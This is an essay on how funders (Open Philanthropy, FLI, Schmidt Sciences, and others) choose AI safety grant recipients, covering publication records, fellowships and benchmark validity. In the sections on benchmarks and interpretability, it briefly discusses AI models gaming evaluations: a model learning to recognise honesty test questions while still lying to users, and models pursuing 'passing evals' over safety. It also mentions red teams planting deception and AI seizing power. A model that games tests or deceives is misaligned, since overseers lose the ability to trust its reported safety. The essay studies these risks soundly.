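A good argument for a narrow list is that it helps build a research field. *New roles on my team*, a 2023 recruitment post, explains that the technical team wanted to build "thriving fields in high priority research areas". Groups working on the same problem can use one another's tools and catch one another's mistakes, which is hard to do across unrelated problems. This argument supports having a list, but it doesn't justify leaving any particular agenda off it. Staff acknowledged that their list was "biased toward areas that our grant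 evaluators have familiarity with" and wasn't meant as an objective ranking.

The call was open to almost anyone willing to do a certain kind of work. It gave an opportunity to a self-taught programmer with an idea for a jailbreak experiment, but it helped a theorist who posts on forums much less, because such theorists usually struggle in their careers because of what they research, and a shorter application form doesn't change that.

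### What came of the call

Good Ventures listed the recipients of the 2021 grants by research direction. Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have done the same for the 2025 call, or to have said how many people applied. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on its technical safety team, put the team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and expected over $140 million in 2025, in a recruitment post titled *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025). If the call cost about what staff had planned, it accounted for less than a third of the 2025 total, and most of the team's money would have gone to grants that didn't have to fit the call's list of 21 areas.

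The team also funds some theoretical work. Open Philanthropy has funded Timaeus, a research group that works on singular learning theory, though perhaps not through this call.

The call also led some applicants to change their proposals. Staff told some of them to revise and resubmit their expressions of interest, and kept the form open for three months after the April deadline so that they could. Mendel says he spends most of his time on such work, which includes writing calls, pitching research agendas to promising people and steering applicants towards "better-targeted or more ambitious proposals". This can improve a weak project. It also lets a funder directly cause the kind of adaptation that selection ratios miss, and the funder may not have to reject anyone to do so.

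Mendel's main example shows that steering can lead away from the usual topics. Jason Gross had asked him for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel granted $1 million to Gross and Rajashree Agrawal to try something ambitious in formal software verification, which isn't one of the 21 areas. They founded a company called Theorem. Mendel had spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas" before he became a grantmaker, which may have helped him see the potential.

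A colleague who replied to the post thought that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory. Mendel had contributed to those sections of the call, and the colleague believed this had brought in better proposals. Because he knew the subjects, he could also assess proposals faster and was more comfortable defending unusual ones. The colleague was helping to recruit more grantmakers and so had a strong reason to emphasise how much one person can do, but the account is specific and fits what staff had already admitted about preferring familiar areas.

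Another reader had earlier criticised Coefficient Giving and had since spoken to its staff three times. This reader concluded that it could fund work on what some researchers regard as the hard parts of alignment, but mostly doesn't, because few of its grantmakers understand those problems in detail. The reader also partly blamed the researchers, because many of them can't describe mainstream experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, and so fail to win the grantmakers' trust. The reader thought one grantmaker who understood both sides might double the amount of very well-directed money.

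These are impressions from three people, two of them employees. They agree that the scope depends heavily on who works there. If they are right, hiring one theorist could help unfashionable mathematics more than removing a dagger from the list would.

### What Coefficient Giving asks for in 2026

The 2025 call is closed. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) wants "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" in 2026 to fill the most important gaps. He also wants the organisation to stay willing to bet on "neglected (and sometimes weird) topics" as it grows. In proactive or "active" grantmaking, staff identify a gap and find someone to fill it. The head of the AI governance team writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that this takes much more staff time than handling renewals and incoming applications.

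Coefficient Giving (2026) named people, rather than funding, as the biggest bottleneck in its grantmaking against catastrophic risks. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same shortage of people among the dozens of other donors who hope to spend heavily on the field. Coefficient Giving's spring recruitment round covered five teams but not the technical safety team, and most of the jobs required no deep technical expertise. Generalists can help theory indirectly, but they can't replace someone who can judge the mathematics. On large grants, Mendel often leaves questions such as whether an organisation has a healthy board to a generalist, which gives him more time for the research itself.

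The scope is also harder for outsiders to see when staff choose the gaps themselves. A theorist whose area is marked with a dagger in an open call can at least dispute the reasons given. With active grantmaking, they may have to work out the priorities from past grants or conversations with staff, which favours people who already know a grantmaker, whether they work at a large laboratory or are well known on LessWrong.

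Coefficient Giving expects to open more calls on AI governance but hasn't decided when. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, has a page titled *Coefficient Giving* that offers fellows a place on Mendel's team. Fellows there may write a section of a future technical call, which usually requires a long literature review and the opinions of many people outside the organisation. The agendas that the section includes will depend a good deal on whom the fellow asks.

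## Choosing applicants: publication records and academic grants

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for a track record only from people whose results would be hard to check. Ten years earlier, the results of nearly all AI safety research were hard to check. The field had few experiments and no agreed methods, and many of the people who knew it well were hoping for grants themselves. A funder new to the subject had good reason to rely on applicants' academic standing.

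A funder needs some knowledge of the subject to judge whether a project's question matters and whether its method could answer it. Funders can also judge applicants by whether they have done good work before, which an outsider can assess fairly well from a publication record, meaning an applicant's past papers, weighted by venue, citations or standing among peers. A professorship is an even quicker guide, since a hiring committee has already read the papers.

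A funder that judges projects may fund a good plan whose author can't carry it out, while one that judges people may fund an excellent scientist who has no useful ideas about safety or little desire to work on it. But judging people has an advantage in a young field, where most early plans will probably fail, because good researchers abandon bad plans.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition

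The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran the first large grant competition for AI safety. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research after its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. FLI offered about $6 million of this in a first round, and Open Philanthropy later added $1,186,000. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 projects were to share about $7 million. That total included $1.5 million for a policy research centre led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

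The Future of Life Institute (FLI) rated proposals by their "expected positive impact per dollar". Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists eight factors behind this rating, without weights. One is the qualifications of the principal investigator, who leads the project. Others include originality and rigour, feasibility, the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding, and what a grant might do for someone's career.

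FLI required applicants to send a full publication list and pick out up to five representative papers. They could add five more on the proposed topic, but these were optional because FLI wanted to encourage people to enter areas "where they may not have had opportunities before". A professor who had never worked on safety could therefore apply with a strong record in another area. FLI judged applicants' interest in safety by the proposed project, which had to aim at making AI more robust or beneficial and not just more capable. FLI also asked for the names of three possible reviewers, but not for letters of recommendation.

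At the Future of Life Institute, a panel first screened summaries of 300 to 500 words. The panel saw about a page on each project alongside the applicant's whole publication record, so the record probably counted for a good deal at this stage. Applicants invited to continue wrote proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists then ranked them. The outside reviewers were "mostly professors and also some industry experts", according to the institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015).

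Open Philanthropy was unusually involved for a donor. One of its programme officers, Howie Lempel, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded. Open Philanthropy told FLI in about May that it planned to give at least $1 million, and its staff attended the final panel meeting in June. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute.

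Amodei also joined the review panel. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), he argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round, and ten did. Staff thought that those ten would have been rejected without him. Four of them eventually won grants, about one in nine of all the grants awarded. Staff took the four grants as a sign that he had improved the selection, though they are weaker evidence of this if he also argued for those proposals at the final meeting.

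Open Philanthropy was pleased with the panel and thought it hadn't unduly favoured either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. The winners included Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who proposed to study systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good with limited resources and was the source of much of the early interest in AI safety. So a process run largely by professors who saw applicants' publication lists did not shut out unusual research. Outsiders can't work out how much it favoured one kind of research over another, because FLI kept the rejected proposals confidential.

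### Grants to professors

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. It made this grant, its largest early academic one, without holding a competition. Staff had discussed supporting Russell's work with him several times.

Most of the reasons Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives for the grant concern the field as a whole. A centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and would give those already interested more time for it. Staff also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. They wrote that Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any "comparably senior, mainstream academic" they knew of,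 and that he had a good reputation throughout the field. They did not set a publication requirement, mention letters of recommendation or say how much each reason counted.

Russell seems to have stood out for his interest in safety, since many professors are senior and well regarded. However, staff compared him only with other senior academics, not with people who were equally worried about AI but had no university chair.

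Staff also planned to judge the result partly by the centre's reputation. They recorded a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. Good Ventures later renewed the grant for another five years, at $11,955,246, according to its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021).

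A respected professor's reputation can also protect research on less fashionable questions. The centre's possible topics included the properties of an ideal system of values and whether values stay stable over the long term. Both would have been hard to turn into a conference paper with a table of results.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $1,337,600 over four years to Percy Liang of Stanford and three of his graduate students. This was one of several grants it planned for "top AI researchers" to train younger people, solve technical problems and establish the field. Liang had earlier received $25,000 just to spend time on the vetting process, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant*.

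Six three-year grants, totalling about $3.4 million, went to adversarial robustness, the study of how to make a model withstand inputs designed to fool it. The largest was $1,430,000 from Open Philanthropy for Aleksander Madry's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. David Wagner's research at Berkeley and Zico Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon received $330,000 each. The other three grants supported people early in their careers: $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington, $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford and $265,000 for Cihang Xie at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

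Open Philanthropy described all six as support for adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". That description states the purpose of the research, but not why Open Philanthropy chose these people or how much their papers, references or own interest in safety counted. Results on this topic are about as easy to assess as any in safety research, because one team attacks a model, another defends it, and both report how often the attack works.

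Staff were more forthcoming about a $100,000 gift for work on machine-learning security by Dan Boneh of Stanford and his student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy's three main reasons were that Tramèr was "a very strong PhD student" doing excellent work, that such work would be very important for AI safety, and that more money for it would nudge the field in a good direction. None concerns whether Boneh or Tramèr cared about the risks of advanced AI. That may not matter, since a defence against attacks works equally well whatever its inventor's motives, though motives matter more when a researcher chooses the next problem.

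### The AI Fellowship

The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for up to five years of a doctorate in AI or machine learning and gave fellows a "broad mandate" to decide for themselves which research would be most valuable. The 2020 fellowship covered tuition and provided a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 for research expenses each year. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) invited students with an interest in "any research topic within AI".

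According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), staff chose the first seven fellows for "academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning" and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI "a central focus of their research". They used the same criteria for the classes of 2019 through 2022, and did not publish weights for the criteria with any class. Letters of recommendation also played some part. In *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Bergal (2021) set the referees' deadline one week after the applicants'.

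| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | More than 180 | Under 4% |
| 2019 | 8 | More than 175 | Under 5% |
| 2020 | 10 | More than 380 | Under 3% |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1% |

With the 11 fellows of 2022, the five classes came to 40 people and about $8.7 million.

The seven people in the first class had strong records. Chris Maddison had won a best paper award at one of the main machine-learning conferences and had been a founding member of the AlphaGo project. Noam Brown had won the same award and created Libratus, the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker. Three of the seven described interests close to safety: Aditi Raghunathan wanted systems that stay reliable under attack, Felix Berkenkamp wanted robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong studied the internal workings of neural networks. The other four described more general problems,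 such as how people learn language.

The 2021 figures weakly suggest that academic achievements did not decide most cases, even though any applicant can claim an interest in the long-term effects of AI and very few have won a best paper award. Staff chose four fellows from 397 applicants, the fewest fellows from the largest pool. They probably had enough money for more, since they took 11 the following year. More than four of the applicants must have been excellent students, so staff may have rejected many of them because of their reasoning or their lack of interest in safety.

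A funder can give more weight to interest and still work through universities. The Future of Life Institute's *PhD Fellows* describes a current fellowship only for research on AI existential safety, roughly the prevention of disasters from which humanity would not recover. The fellowship reimburses short-listed candidates for the cost of applying to up to five doctoral programmes, so it can help people enter academia.

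### What happened after the grants

People who favour choosing applicants by their record expect it to predict competence. The results of the 2015 competition support this only modestly. Open Philanthropy looked at the first-year reports of the eight projects nearest the funding cutoff and thought that six had gone fairly well. However, all eight had passed the same review, and nobody compared them with applicants who had weak records but good ideas. By early 2017, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Academics tend to produce papers and workshops whatever the subject, so these counts are weak evidence about safety.

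Open Philanthropy was more worried about what the researchers were working on. After a year and a half, its staff had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that are nominally about safety but in practice continue what the researchers would have done anyway. FLI had foreseen this problem, which it called "fishing for money", and promised neither to fund such proposals nor to renew any it had funded by mistake. But this rule is hard to enforce when applicants are chosen for their past work. A reviewer who sees ten papers on planning under uncertainty and a proposal for an eleventh will naturally conclude that the applicant is well qualified. Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to change their research direction even slightly, which suggests that many will not change it much for a small grant.

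A second argument for the criterion is that it brings established researchers into the field, and Liang is a good example. Open Philanthropy gave his group another $1,500,000 in 2021. It later paid $250,000 for an engineer on his Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which it describes as a project that runs many tests of models' capability, safety and fairness. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* reports a further $2,937,000 for a test of how well language-model agents can carry out cyberattacks. The first grant therefore began a long connection with safety, although the same funder paid each time and Liang might have built some of these tests anyway. He also brought the methods of his own field with him, and two of the three later grants were for evaluation, the most legible kind of research.

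Grantees can later influence what research others are funded to do. Jacob Steinhardt, then at Stanford, received $88,050 for a summer programme in the 2015 grant competition. He became one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and then a professor at Berkeley, where he received $1,111,000 to pay students, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*. Owain Evans won a 2015 grant to infer what people want from their choices, allowing for procrastination and bad planning. In 2021 both men helped to write Open Philanthropy's call for work on deep learning. Neither had converted from mainstream research, since Evans was already asking in 2015 whether a machine could learn the whole of human values. Still, winners of the 2015 round helped to set the scope of the 2021 one, so an early preference for certain people can affect funding years later.

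The third claim is about respectability, which AI safety research had little of in 2015. Open Philanthropy credited FLI's conference with getting prominent people to take AI risk more seriously, and leading machine-learning researchers signed the open letter that followed. Partly because of that letter, an NSF programme director contacted Russell, who pressed for language similar to the letter's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. The director would probably not have contacted a forum writer with the same opinions. Open Philanthropy believed that the competition had made safety research seem more legitimate, but it didn't know by how much, and it thought its own money had contributed relatively little to this.

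The wish for respectability also changed how staff valued grants to insiders. They thought the eight recipients from the effective altruism community would have been somewhat likely to do similar work without the competition, so they expected only minor benefits from including them. A professor who turns to safety because of a grant adds someone to the field, whereas a committed theorist may have carried on regardless. This reasoning is sensible, but it gives funders a reason to offer committed theorists very little money because they are willing to work for low pay.

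Academic standing also takes years to build, so it can lag behind the science. Deep learning was already a leading topic in AI research in 2015, but Open Philanthropy noticed that it was somewhat scarce among the winning projects. The reviewers may not have been to blame, because several strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds. Staff suspected that a long application for a modest sum had put those researchers off. By 2021 Open Philanthropy had written a call for proposals focused on deep learning.

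### Rules that exclude people before review

FLI's rules allowed anyone to be a principal investigator, including people "lacking conventional academic credentials or publications". Applicants did not need an institution for the first round, but they needed one for the second because FLI paid grants through a charitable fund that sent the money to institutions, and US law limits which institutions such a fund can support. FLI offered to suggest organisations that would administer a grant for someone without an employer. Still, an independent researcher invited to the second round in late March had about eight weeks to find one while writing the full proposal.

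A university affiliation was not always enough. The university had to accept the applicant as a principal investigator, the head of department had to sign the proposal, and someone in the department whose post would outlast the grant had to act as host. A researcher on a two-year contract who wanted to lead a three-year project therefore needed a colleague with a longer-lasting post to agree to host it, and the project could fail at this point even if no reviewer thought it was bad.

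FLI also limited overhead, the part of a grant that an institution keeps for administration and buildings, to 15%. If the limit applies to the project's costs, a host that normally adds 50% to a $100,000 project receives $15,000 instead of $50,000 and has to find the other $35,000 elsewhere. A rich university can cover the shortfall to keep a professor happy, but a small charity that hosts one independent researcher may not be able to. According to Open Philanthropy, even university applicants were unsure when to negotiate an exception.

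Small budgets also favoured applicants who already had a salary. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy was later surprised to find that many of the three-year projects cost only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect to pay for one graduate student. A salaried professor can do useful work with that amount, but someone without a salary has to cover rent and health insurance from it as well as the research.

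Only doctoral students could hold the AI Fellowship. This is reasonable for a scheme that pays tuition, but it meant that university admissions committees made the first selection, and they weren't looking for people interested in AI safety. For the safety fellowship it announced in 2026, OpenAI puts research ability, technical judgement and execution "over specific credentials". Applicants therefore don't need a university affiliation, but they still have to supply references from people OpenAI will find credible.

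A funder that wants more outsiders may have to help them apply as well as drop its formal rules. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call was open to independent researchers, but none received a grant. Open Philanthropy did help Liang apply, with a $25,000 planning grant. By the Long-Term Future Fund's estimate of what a year of work costs, the same amount would have paid for an independent researcher to spend three months writing a proposal and looking for a host.

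## Asking for measurable results: Schmidt Sciences and evaluation grants

A funder that would rather not judge applicants by their past can ask them to promise a measurable output, which is a result that other people can check, such as a benchmark score, a dataset, a proof or a working system. This criterion can help newcomers, since a reviewer can inspect a stranger's dataset as easily as a professor's. It helps much less when an applicant's research doesn't produce anything to inspect.

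How strict the criterion is depends on who checks the results and when. Before the grant, reviewers can only judge whether the promised result would be valuable and whether the team could produce it. During the grant, staff can compare progress with a schedule, as with ARIA's milestones. After the grant, other researchers can download the result and test whether it works.

Schmidt Sciences seems to check grantees' work lightly while a grant is running. In its 2026 call for interpretability research, it asked for interim and final reports and for meetings with programme officers, but described the meetings as "not evaluative". A grantee who misses a target may therefore face no consequences until they apply for more money. The public can also check grantees' work through Schmidt Sciences' *Scientific Outputs*, a catalogue of their papers, code, datasets, tools and reports. The safety programme's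 entries for 2025 include work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

### From testing models to forecasting misalignment

In *SAFE-AI* (2024), the programme's first research agenda, Schmidt Sciences staff complained that the scientific basis for safety benchmarks was "rarely clear" and that better models quickly surpassed them. They wanted principles for building tests that would stay useful as the technology changed. One problem was contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training and can answer from memory. Another was that results from small or open models might not carry over to the largest ones.

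Schmidt Sciences would not fund new methods of making models safer, although it expected some to emerge from the research anyway. It also excluded work on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and on models that copy themselves or acquire resources. It excluded conventional formal verification partly because staff doubted that it could establish anything important about the largest models, and partly because ARIA planned to fund it.

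Schmidt Sciences asked for applicants' records as well as promised results. Jean-Charles (2024) told computing researchers in *Call for Proposals* that submissions should include CVs and build on the applicants' existing work. The 27 winners shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. The three that Schmidt Sciences named in its announcement were all prominent academics: Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Quebec, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, whose robustness research Open Philanthropy had also funded. The programme was partly intended to draw on "underutilized academic expertise". Grantees also received computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models.

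The project titles in Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* mostly match the agenda. Several concern contamination, automated scoring or building benchmarks. But two, "Formal Verification of Software" and "Benchmarks for AI Agents and Cybersecurity", are close to topics the agenda excluded. Staff may have made exceptions for good proposals, or the projects may differ from what their titles suggest.

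The second call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), was narrower and faster. It concerned models that use extra computing while answering a question, usually by writing out a chain of reasoning. Applicants had 500 words to name the most critical safety problem or opportunity this had created and explain how they would address it. Projects could cost up to $500,000 and had to finish within 12 to 18 months. Staff wanted "concrete outputs", and their criteria for full proposals included fit with the call and with the basic research in the agenda, novelty, the "track record of applicant" and the likelihood that the research would "truly move the needle in AI safety".

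An 18-month deadline suits researchers who already know what to measure. Someone who expects to spend the first year working out what "honest reasoning" means can't responsibly promise a tool by then. Schmidt Sciences lists 19 projects on this subject. One appears to be Aylin Caliskan's study of when language models reason towards a conclusion they already favour. It received $300,000, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026). Another team, including Atlas Wang of UT Austin, is trying to remove sensitive knowledge from a model's written reasoning as well as its final answers.

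| Schmidt Sciences call | Subject | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety call, 2024 | Testing and evaluating language models | About $370,000 on average | Not stated in the announcement |
| Inference-time compute, 2025 | Safety of models that reason before answering | Up to $500,000 | 12–18 months |
| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Understanding, predicting and controlling risks from the most advanced AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above | 1–3 years |
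| Interpretability pilot, 2026 | Detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour | $300,000–$1 million | 1–3 years |
| Multi-agent safety, 2026 (joint call) | Risks from AI systems that interact | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1 million | 1–2 years |

By 2026 the programme included making models safer, which had previously been out of scope. In 2024 its goal was technical methods for "testing and evaluating LLMs". The 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call has three aims. The first is to "characterize and forecast misalignment", which means explaining why trained models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and predicting when they will. The second is to develop measurements that generalise and interventions that "control what AI systems learn (not just what they say)". The third is to oversee AI that is better than people at the task in question, and to deal with risks from groups of AI systems.

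A team can finish a benchmark and hand it over, but a forecast, such as a claim that some signal during training predicts later misbehaviour, has to be tested on later models. New models appear often enough for a three-year project to test a few such forecasts, though it probably couldn't test one about AI far beyond human ability.

Schmidt Sciences had staff and outside reviewers judge these proposals "holistically" on six considerations: fit with the agenda, "scientific quality and rigor", "potential impact", feasibility, "team expertise" and cost. To score well on impact, applicants needed a plausible argument that success would "meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". The applicant's track record is no longer a separate criterion. "Team expertise" covers whether the team suits the project and has enough time for it. This helps capable outsiders, though most reviewers will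 still look at the CV. Staff preferred collaborations among several laboratories and were most interested in proposals for the larger grants.

Schmidt Sciences promised decisions for summer 2026 but appears not to have announced any awards from this call by early October. Decisions on the interpretability pilot were due at the same time. The joint call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, closed in August, and decisions are expected in the autumn. We don't yet know whether the broader wording has attracted different researchers or only led to larger grants for the same ones.

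### What Open Philanthropy required of a benchmark

In early 2025, alongside its call covering 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy ran a separate one on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. It wanted tests of abilities that could contribute to a global catastrophe, including much of what Schmidt Sciences had excluded a few months earlier. Some AI companies had promised to take precautions, such as pausing training, if their models reached certain levels of ability. Open Philanthropy worried that the tests were too immature to show when a model had reached those levels.

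A new benchmark had to measure something relevant to a catastrophic risk, test agents that can pursue a task over many steps, follow good scientific practice, have construct validity and be difficult.

Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. Open Philanthropy explained that a model with a high score should perform well in the real domain, and one with a low score should perform badly. A multiple-choice benchmark for cyberattacks could fail in either direction, because a model might know the terminology but be unable to break into a system, or be able to break in but answer the questions poorly. Staff preferred tasks that resemble the work of human professionals and are essential to an attack. A high score should also require a model to work out the intermediate steps itself, since listing them in order would complete part of the task for it.

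The difficulty requirement was meant to keep benchmarks from becoming useless as soon as models improved. Staff suggested tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. They mentioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models had scored under 2% when it was released, and OpenAI had since reported a score of 25%.

Difficult tasks are expensive, so benchmarks made of them are usually small. Suppose a team writes 20 tasks that each take an expert three days, and pays three experts to attempt every one for comparison. Their attempts take 180 days in total. If a model then solves ten of the tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. A well-funded laboratory can afford more tasks, but a graduate student may have to choose between a benchmark that is too easy and one that is too small.

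Open Philanthropy also wanted authors to keep some questions private, document how they had run the model, and compare scores on the private and public questions. If a model does much better on the public questions, they were probably in its training data. An ordinary machine-learning reviewer can check all of this, but only someone who knows how real attacks work can assess the argument that a task is a bottleneck in one.

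### When the score improves and the risk does not

Suppose a team promises to reduce how often a model lies on 500 test questions from 20% to 5%. The team trains the model on similar questions and reaches 4%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise such questions while still lying to its users as often as before. The final report would look the same in either case, even if nobody on the team cheated.

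Schmidt Sciences describes the same substitution in AI, where training may lead a model to pursue "passing evals" instead of "being safe". A grantee who has promised a score is under similar pressure, because the funder asked for the score and the risk is much harder to observe.

A grantee who promises a new benchmark, rather than a better score on an old one, has no temptation to train for the test, but the new benchmark may still measure the wrong thing. For example, Open Philanthropy helped pay for LAB-Bench through its earlier call for agent benchmarks. The British and American AI safety institutes used LAB-Bench to test new models before release, so by the usual standards the grant was a success. Yet Open Philanthropy noted that it measures skills such as designing scientific protocols and reasoning about tables and figures, which fall short of the ability to cause a catastrophe. Any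 model that improves at science in general should improve at these skills. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories, which showed that it had become a better scientific assistant but not how much more dangerous it had become.

Low scores on such a test are still informative, because a model that can't read a table is unlikely to design a weapon. High scores neither rule out the danger nor show that it is present. The 2025 call was partly an attempt to fund tests that could show when it is present.

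Confusing ability with safety does more harm when people take a high score as good news. If a benchmark for honesty or good judgement mostly rewards general ability, a company can report progress on safety each time it releases a larger model. Schmidt Sciences observed in its 2024 agenda that better models were surpassing safety benchmarks. This would happen if the benchmarks partly measured ability, but also if the models were getting safer, so the trend alone doesn't show why scores rose.

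A reviewer can check for this by collecting the scores of a dozen or more models on the proposed benchmark and on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the benchmark and the tests rank the models in nearly the same order, the benchmark adds little. The reviewer can then compare two models of about equal ability, only one of which has had safety training. A test of honesty should give them different scores. Applicants can run both comparisons on a small pilot version before they apply for funding, and if they haven't, a reviewer can reasonably ask why.

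This check works differently for dangerous capabilities. The ability to carry out cyberattacks should rise with general ability, so a close correlation with other tests doesn't prove that a cyberattack benchmark is bad. Correlations also can't show whether the benchmark's tasks resemble an attack closely enough, so the reviewer has to judge that directly.

### How far a demand for validity helps

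Funders know about these problems, and their best reply is that good criteria already address them. Schmidt Sciences told applicants in 2026 that proposals commonly failed because they offered benchmarks "without a credible validity argument". It wanted evidence of construct validity, predictive validity (scores on the test predict behaviour in actual use) and robustness to people who train models to pass the test. Under these criteria, the team that reduced lying on 500 questions would have had to explain why lying should also decrease elsewhere.

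Schmidt Sciences also asked for measurable results in its interpretability pilot, which sought methods that detect when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. These methods had to outperform ones that don't look inside the model. A method that visualises a network's internals but detects no more lies than simple questioning would fail this test. Staff also welcomed negative results showing where simple training beats interpretability-based methods, so a team could meet the funder's aims by reporting that its own approach had performed worse.

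Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a separate competition between red teams and blue teams, in which the blue teams must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour they don't know about in advance. This is a much stronger check than a promised score because blue teams can't tune their tools to a published list of questions. It still depends on what deceptions the red teams think to plant, since a tool that finds all of them may miss one that arises on its own during training.

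Validity is harder to establish for the worst risks. If a test predicts how often a medical chatbot will mislead patients, researchers can check it against real conversations within months. They can't check a test of whether an AI system would seize power this way, because there is no record of such seizures. Open Philanthropy admitted that construct validity is "often difficult to assess" even for the abilities in its own call. Reviewers then have to rely on arguments about how a catastrophe would unfold, which applicants can learn to write convincingly, just as they learned to promise a benchmark.

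The demand for validity should stop most careless benchmarks and some that are easy to train for. It offers much less protection when the risk lies in future systems, which tend to worry AI safety funders most. Even so, it is better than rewarding whatever is easiest to count, because applicants have to think about what "deception" is and how a laboratory test relates to it. An ordinary machine-learning conference might not have required this conceptual work, though the funder pays for it only when it comes with a measurement.

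### Whether theory could win

The criterion itself does not exclude theory, because a proof is a measurable output that someone can check without a computer cluster. The scope of each call for proposals matters more than the criterion.

In its first call, Schmidt Sciences asked how statistics, theoretical computer science and the science of measurement could give "quantifiable levels of assurance" about AI systems. It excluded conventional formal verification, except for certified robustness, which guarantees that small changes to an input can't change a model's output. A theorist with a new guarantee for language models could therefore have won a grant without many experiments. Two of the funded titles, "A Conformal Safety Assurance Framework for Large Language Models" and "Multi-Agent AI Safety via Dynamic Games", sound at least partly mathematical.

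The 2025 call was also open to some theory. Schmidt Sciences listed "theoretical analyses" first among acceptable results but ruled out "broad alignment theory" unrelated to inference-time compute. "Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm" may be an example of the theory it allowed.

Theorists would probably have needed an experimental partner for Schmidt Sciences' 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call. Schmidt Sciences asked which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice. It said that most earlier work on overseeing superhuman AI had been theoretical, and that it now wanted experiments because models had become good enough for them. This is a sensible reason to pay for experiments, but it leaves less money for anyone who thinks the theory is unfinished. Applicants also had to describe "concrete activities, experiments, analyses, and baselines", and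 a mathematician who doesn't yet know which lemma will matter could honestly describe only some of these.

The interpretability pilot was effectively closed to pure theory, since methods had to beat a baseline. The benchmark part of Open Philanthropy's capability call was effectively closed to it too. The call's other parts, on the science of evaluation and on giving outside auditors access to models, were more open to theory. For example, a statistician could have proposed a better way to estimate error, or a cryptographer could have proposed a way to confirm which model an auditor had tested.

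Agent foundations proposals would have struggled in all of them. Critch's post about programs that cooperate by finding proofs about one another comes closest to the 2026 agenda, in which Schmidt Sciences asked for "commitment devices" and ways of verifying private information among AI agents. To compete, Critch would probably have to build language-model agents that read one another's code, then measure how often they cooperate. That might be a good project, but it would test whether language models can imitate the idealised programs, whereas the original question was what ideal reasoners would do.

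Schmidt Sciences doesn't seem to mind where an idea first appeared. Its two main calls of 2026 reached readers of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, individual researchers could apply, and the research agenda cites Janus alongside conference papers. However, it limits overhead to 10%, even less than the 15% the Future of Life Institute allowed in 2015, so a small charity would struggle to host an independent grantee. The grants are also too large for a lone theorist. If a year of one person's work costs about $100,000, the smallest grant in the interpretability pilot would have paid for three years, and the larger grants in the main call were meant for teams.

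Schmidt Sciences may support some theorists indirectly through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which it has joined. The project's first 60 awards include work in mathematics and learning theory, according to the institute.

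## Review by government panels: the NSF and the UK AI Security Institute

Officials who spend public money have to defend their grants to people who doubt the research's value, usually by saying that independent experts thought well of the proposal. The NSF calls its system of expert assessment merit review, and in 2023 began using it for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the AI safety programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a larger programme with looser eligibility rules.

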